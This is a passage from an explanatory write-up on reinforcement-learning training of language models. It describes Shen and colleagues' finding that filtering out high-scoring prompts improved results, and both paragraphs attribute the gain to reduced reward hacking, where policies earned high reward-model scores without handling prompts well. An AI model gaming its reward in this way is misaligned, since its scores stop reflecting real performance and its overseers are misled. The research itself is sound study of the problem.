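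Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. They first normalised scores within each task area, because the score distributions differed between areas. With these prompts added to the original million, the smaller policy kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the baseline levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results. Avoiding high-scoring prompts seems to help, as expected from Peng's explanation, but Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit to less reward hacking. A high score from their reward model often did not mean the policy had handled the prompt well.

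They didn't test separately for forgetting, so a falling test score could reflect either failure. But how long scores kept rising depended on the type of reward. Scores rose throughout training when programs checked the answers. They rose until about step 2,800 with a generative reward model that saw the correct answer, and until about step 2,100 with one that saw only the SFT model's best answer. This suggests hacking, although the tasks also differed between the types of reward.
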